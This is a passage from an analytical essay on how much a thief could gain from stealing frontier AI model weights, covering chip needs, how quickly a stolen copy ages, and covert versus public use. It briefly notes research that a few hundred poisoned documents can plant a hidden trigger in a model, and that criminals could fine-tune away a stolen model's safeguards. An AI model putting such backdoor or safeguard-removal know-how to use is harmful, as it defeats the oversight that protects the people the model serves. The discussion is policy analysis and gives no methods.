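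The model needs the leftover memory for its conversations. For each one, it stores intermediate results for the text so far, so that it doesn't have to process everything again for each new word. Suppose each conversation takes 1 gigabyte (an invented figure, since the real one depends on the model and the length of the text). The eight accelerators can then handle at most 78 conversations at once, which is plenty for a small team of analysts. A public service with 100,000 simultaneous conversations would need nearly 1,300 such servers, with more than 10,000 accelerators, plus spare machines for busy hours and breakdowns.

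Hard questions cost even more to answer. In 2024 RAND put the cost of running a leading model at less than half a cent per 1,000 tokens. But Toby Ord's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* notes that OpenAI had demonstrated its o3 model using 10,000 times as much computing as its smallest reasoning model, o1-mini. With 10,000 times the computing, an answer that normally costs half a cent would cost $50.

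Outsiders can't calculate how many accelerators the leading closed models would need, because the models' sizes are unpublished. RAND cites an estimate that GPT-4's weights took up terabytes, and *AI 2027* describes a hypothetical stolen model of about 3 terabytes, which would need at least 22 of the same accelerators. A government or a large company could get that much hardware, but a hobbyist could not.

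None of the software thefts involved a shortage of this kind. Sinovel's turbines already contained AMSC's converters, and Guotong could make close copies. Leading accelerators are harder to copy because making them requires some of the most complicated machinery in the world, so a thief has to buy, rent or smuggle them. Lohn (2026), in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, told a commission of the US Congress that Chinese companies had smuggled billions of dollars' worth of restricted AI chips. That is enough to run many copies of a stolen model, but the thief can't use the same chips to train his own model while they are running the stolen one.

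### Other chips and a finished product

If the thief uses different chips from the victim's, his engineers have to port the inference code. Huawei and SiliconFlow probably took more than 37 days to get DeepSeek's R1 into service on Ascend chips, and they had instructions and code that a thief might not get. But a thief with smuggled Nvidia chips could avoid much of this work if the victim also used Nvidia chips. A company with several kinds of accelerator could pick the most suitable.

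Customers expect a model to search the web, work with their files and recover when something fails halfway through a long task. Someone who stole only the weights would lack the programs, such as Claude Code, that let a model do this. He might make mistakes in writing his own, as WannaCry's makers did mostly in the parts they added themselves. But he could use free tools for open-weight models, and a stolen model that is good at programming could help him write more, whereas a stolen radio program can't help its thief design a radio.

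### A stolen copy ages

Hytera was able to sell radios containing Motorola's code for almost ten years partly because customers' needs and the radio standard changed slowly. The best AI models change every few months, but a stolen copy stays as it was on the day of the theft.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into its Capabilities Index. OpenAI's o1, a leading model released in December 2024, scored 142.7. A thief who stole weights of that quality the same month and took 21 months to launch a product, as Hytera did, would have launched in September 2026, when the best model scored 167. The table compares this with a three-month delay, using Epoch's recent trend of about 14 points a year to estimate the best model's score in March 2025.

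| Delay | Launch | Stolen model | Frontier at launch | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | March 2025 | 142.7 | About 146 | About 3.5 points |
| 21 months | September 2026 | 142.7 | 167 | 24.3 points |

The scale has no natural zero, so a gap of 24 points doesn't mean that the stolen model is 24 per cent worse. The gap is also an average over many kinds of test, so it doesn't show which tasks the older model would fail. A model from 2024 may summarise intercepted emails almost as well as the best one from 2026, but the difference between them may determine whether the thief can find any software flaws that everyone else has missed.

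The index also doesn't measure how many copies of a model a company can run. A company with an equally good model but a tenth of the chips can do about a tenth of the work. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that some observers say higher benchmark scores don't prove that China has solved its problems with computing power and infrastructure.

Comparing the stolen model with the frontier also overstates the value of the theft, because the thief could have used another model. DeepSeek had published R1, a comparable model, in January, so even the thief who launched in March would have offered customers little that they couldn't already download for free.

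A company that trains its own models gains roughly its lag behind the victim minus the time it needs to get the stolen model working. According to Axios, the former White House AI adviser David Sacks said in June 2026 that the United States led China by six to nine months. Lohn put the usual gap at about half a year. If a Chinese company six months behind the leaders gets a stolen model working in three months, it gains three months, or about 3.5 points on Epoch's index. If it needs six months, it gains nothing, because its own model is as good by then. If it needs 21 months, its own models will have overtaken the stolen one 15 months earlier. These figures assume that the victim had just released the model. A model stolen four months before its release would give the thief another four months.

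Training a replacement also gets cheaper. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that between 2012 and 2023 better methods halved the computing needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. If that continued, the saving after 21 months would be

2^(21 ÷ 8) ≈ 6.2

so a company that knew the new methods could train an equal model with about a sixth of the computing. Ord thinks the cost has been falling fourfold each year once cheaper hardware is included, which would make the replacement about eleven times cheaper over the same period. After three months, Ord's rate would reduce the cost by less than a third, so a quick thief would keep most of what he took.

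### Are weights a finished product?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes the boldest argument that stolen weights are enough on their own. In "Lock Down the Labs", a 2024 essay from *Situational Awareness*, he writes that an adversary only has to steal this one file to match trillions of dollars of investment and decades of work. He compares this to the Nazis getting an exact duplicate of every atomic bomb made at Los Alamos, which would have spared them from learning how to build one.

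In RAND's less dramatic version, the weights are the result of the computing, data and improvements in method that went into training, so whoever takes them benefits from all three without having to reproduce any. Cohen and Levinthal's absorptive capacity would then matter much less, because the thief only has to ask the model questions and doesn't have to understand what it has learned.

In the fictional scenario *AI 2027*, an American developer has a model called Agent-1 that speeds up AI research. *AI 2027* estimates that China could do its own research nearly 50 per cent faster if it stole Agent-1's weights, but China waits and steals the better Agent-2 instead.

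One argument that a thief would struggle to use stolen weights draws on research on weapons. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* contrasts Imperial Germany, which built a rival to Britain's Dreadnought battleship, with modern China, which struggles to upgrade its jet fighters. The paper concludes that imitation no longer saves time or money when the technology is this complex. An article on Chinese drones in War on the Rocks, an American defence website, quotes the former defence secretary Ashton Carter and his co-authors on tacit knowledge: "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen."

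Lohn makes a similar argument about AI and chips. He says China has benefited from stolen blueprints but would benefit more from the knowledge needed to turn them into working systems. His example is the extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, which prints the finest patterns on computer chips. It is hard to build even from stolen designs, and keeping it running takes engineers with decades of experience.

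The comparison is more convincing for AI research than for weights. A company that steals notes on a training method must still make the method work, as it would with a blueprint. Stolen weights are closer to the machine itself, and unlike a lithography machine, the file doesn't wear out. The company's accelerators will fail and its software will have bugs, but a Chinese AI company handles such problems every day with its own models.

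The need for computing power is a stronger objection, especially if developers improve their models mainly by letting them compute for longer on each question, as Ord imagined. The more a model's ability comes from training instead, the more of it a thief gets with the weights.

Aschenbrenner also concedes that stealing GPT-4 without the recipe for making it would not do much for China. He worried about a later model that could carry out AI research, because China could use it to build better models instead of being stuck with an ageing copy. One reply is that research needs chips for experiments, and the victim would have the same model and more chips. In *AI 2027*, China has about 12 per cent of the world's computing power for AI in mid-2026 and devotes almost half of that to its leading project.

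The scenario's thieves don't benefit at once, either. After the theft, the Chinese company "scrambles" to make Agent-2 run efficiently. It was about six months behind the Americans in 2026 and is still two months behind late in 2027. Russia routinely steals research secrets but gets little use out of them because it has no major AI project of its own, as Cohen and Levinthal would predict. A story can't be evidence of what would happen, but even people who take the theft of weights very seriously assumed the thief would need engineers and chips.

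Aschenbrenner's answer to the shortage of chips is that China may be able to build data centres and power stations faster than the United States, in which case an equally good model might be enough for China to win. This depends on how many advanced chips China can make or buy, and stolen weights don't give it any.

Lohn's testimony also includes an argument against his own position. Businesses that use AI agents increasingly write down what their engineers used to know from experience, because the agents need the information in digital form. A thief could then copy know-how that once required hiring someone like Chia. AI developers are among the heaviest users of AI, so they may be losing the protection of tacit knowledge sooner than most businesses.

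Most of the limits of absorptive capacity probably don't apply to a thief who only wants to run the stolen model. More of them apply if he wants to adapt it, and nearly all do if he wants to build a better one.

### What the thief wants the model for

Covert internal use requires the least absorptive capacity. An intelligence agency could run the model on one or two servers and let a few dozen analysts type requests in ordinary language. The agency would need engineers who could set up a large open-weight model, but no AI researchers. It wouldn't have to compete on price, the analysts could wait a day if the service crashed, and nobody outside would see the model's answers.

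In April 2026 Lohn thought China had growing reasons to steal frontier weights. The leading models had begun to give their users an advantage in hacking, and Anthropic had not made its Mythos model generally available, so he said China would have to steal Mythos to learn what it could do. He also gave a reason for caution. Research had shown that as few as 250 documents in a model's training data could plant a hidden trigger that changes how it behaves, and China's government already worries about depending on foreign technology. An agency could test a stolen model but couldn't be sure it had found every trigger.

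Running a public service would be much harder. Banerjee argues that a state such as Russia couldn't compete with OpenAI on price, because it lacks the chips and would serve fewer customers. The developer could also release a better model. And it could identify its stolen one, for instance by having trained it in advance to respond in a particular way to a secret passphrase. The developer could test a suspicious chatbot remotely, whereas Motorola waited years for evidence from inside Hytera's radios.

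A large Chinese company would be better placed than Russia to use stolen weights, since it may already have the chips and customers. But according to Lohn, Chinese developers try to reach as many users as possible with cheap models that are good enough for most purposes. A stolen model that is expensive to run wouldn't fit that strategy well.

The thief might want to train the model further so that it knows his own documents or carries out requests that the original refuses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that criminals could remove a stolen model's safeguards, and that they would lack a legitimate developer's legal or commercial reasons for restraint. The people who downloaded NovelAI's model and miqu were adapting them within five days. Adapting a frontier model is a larger job. Retraining all the weights takes several times as much memory as running the model, because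 the training program stores extra numbers for each weight. Training a small add-on network, as NovelAI's downloaders did, takes much less. In either case, the thief needs good examples to train on and someone who can tell whether the model has improved.

Learning how the developer made the model takes the most absorptive capacity. Banerjee expects the weights to reveal the architecture and not much else, unless the developer trained the model on its own internal documents, in which case the thief could ask the model how it was made. A reader commented that even this might not work, because a model can't necessarily recite how it was trained. Even if Brass-Gershovich and colleagues are right that weights can reveal some methods, only experienced researchers would recognise a new method from the weights.

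A company that mainly wants to improve its own models may not need stolen weights. It can instead train on the answers of a rival's model, which is called distillation. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, notes that distillation gets around the protection of weights altogether. It also saves the company's scarce chips, because the rival's data centres produce the answers. With stolen weights, the company would have to produce the answers on its own chips, but the victim couldn't cut off its access, and the company could learn from an unreleased model.

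Banerjee sees the most value in stealing an unreleased model that greatly speeds up AI research. The thief could keep it secret, run it on its own servers and use the head start to build better models before the stolen copy went out of date. But this covert use does need absorptive capacity. The model might suggest a hundred experiments in an afternoon, but the thief would still need the chips to run them and researchers who could tell which were worth running.
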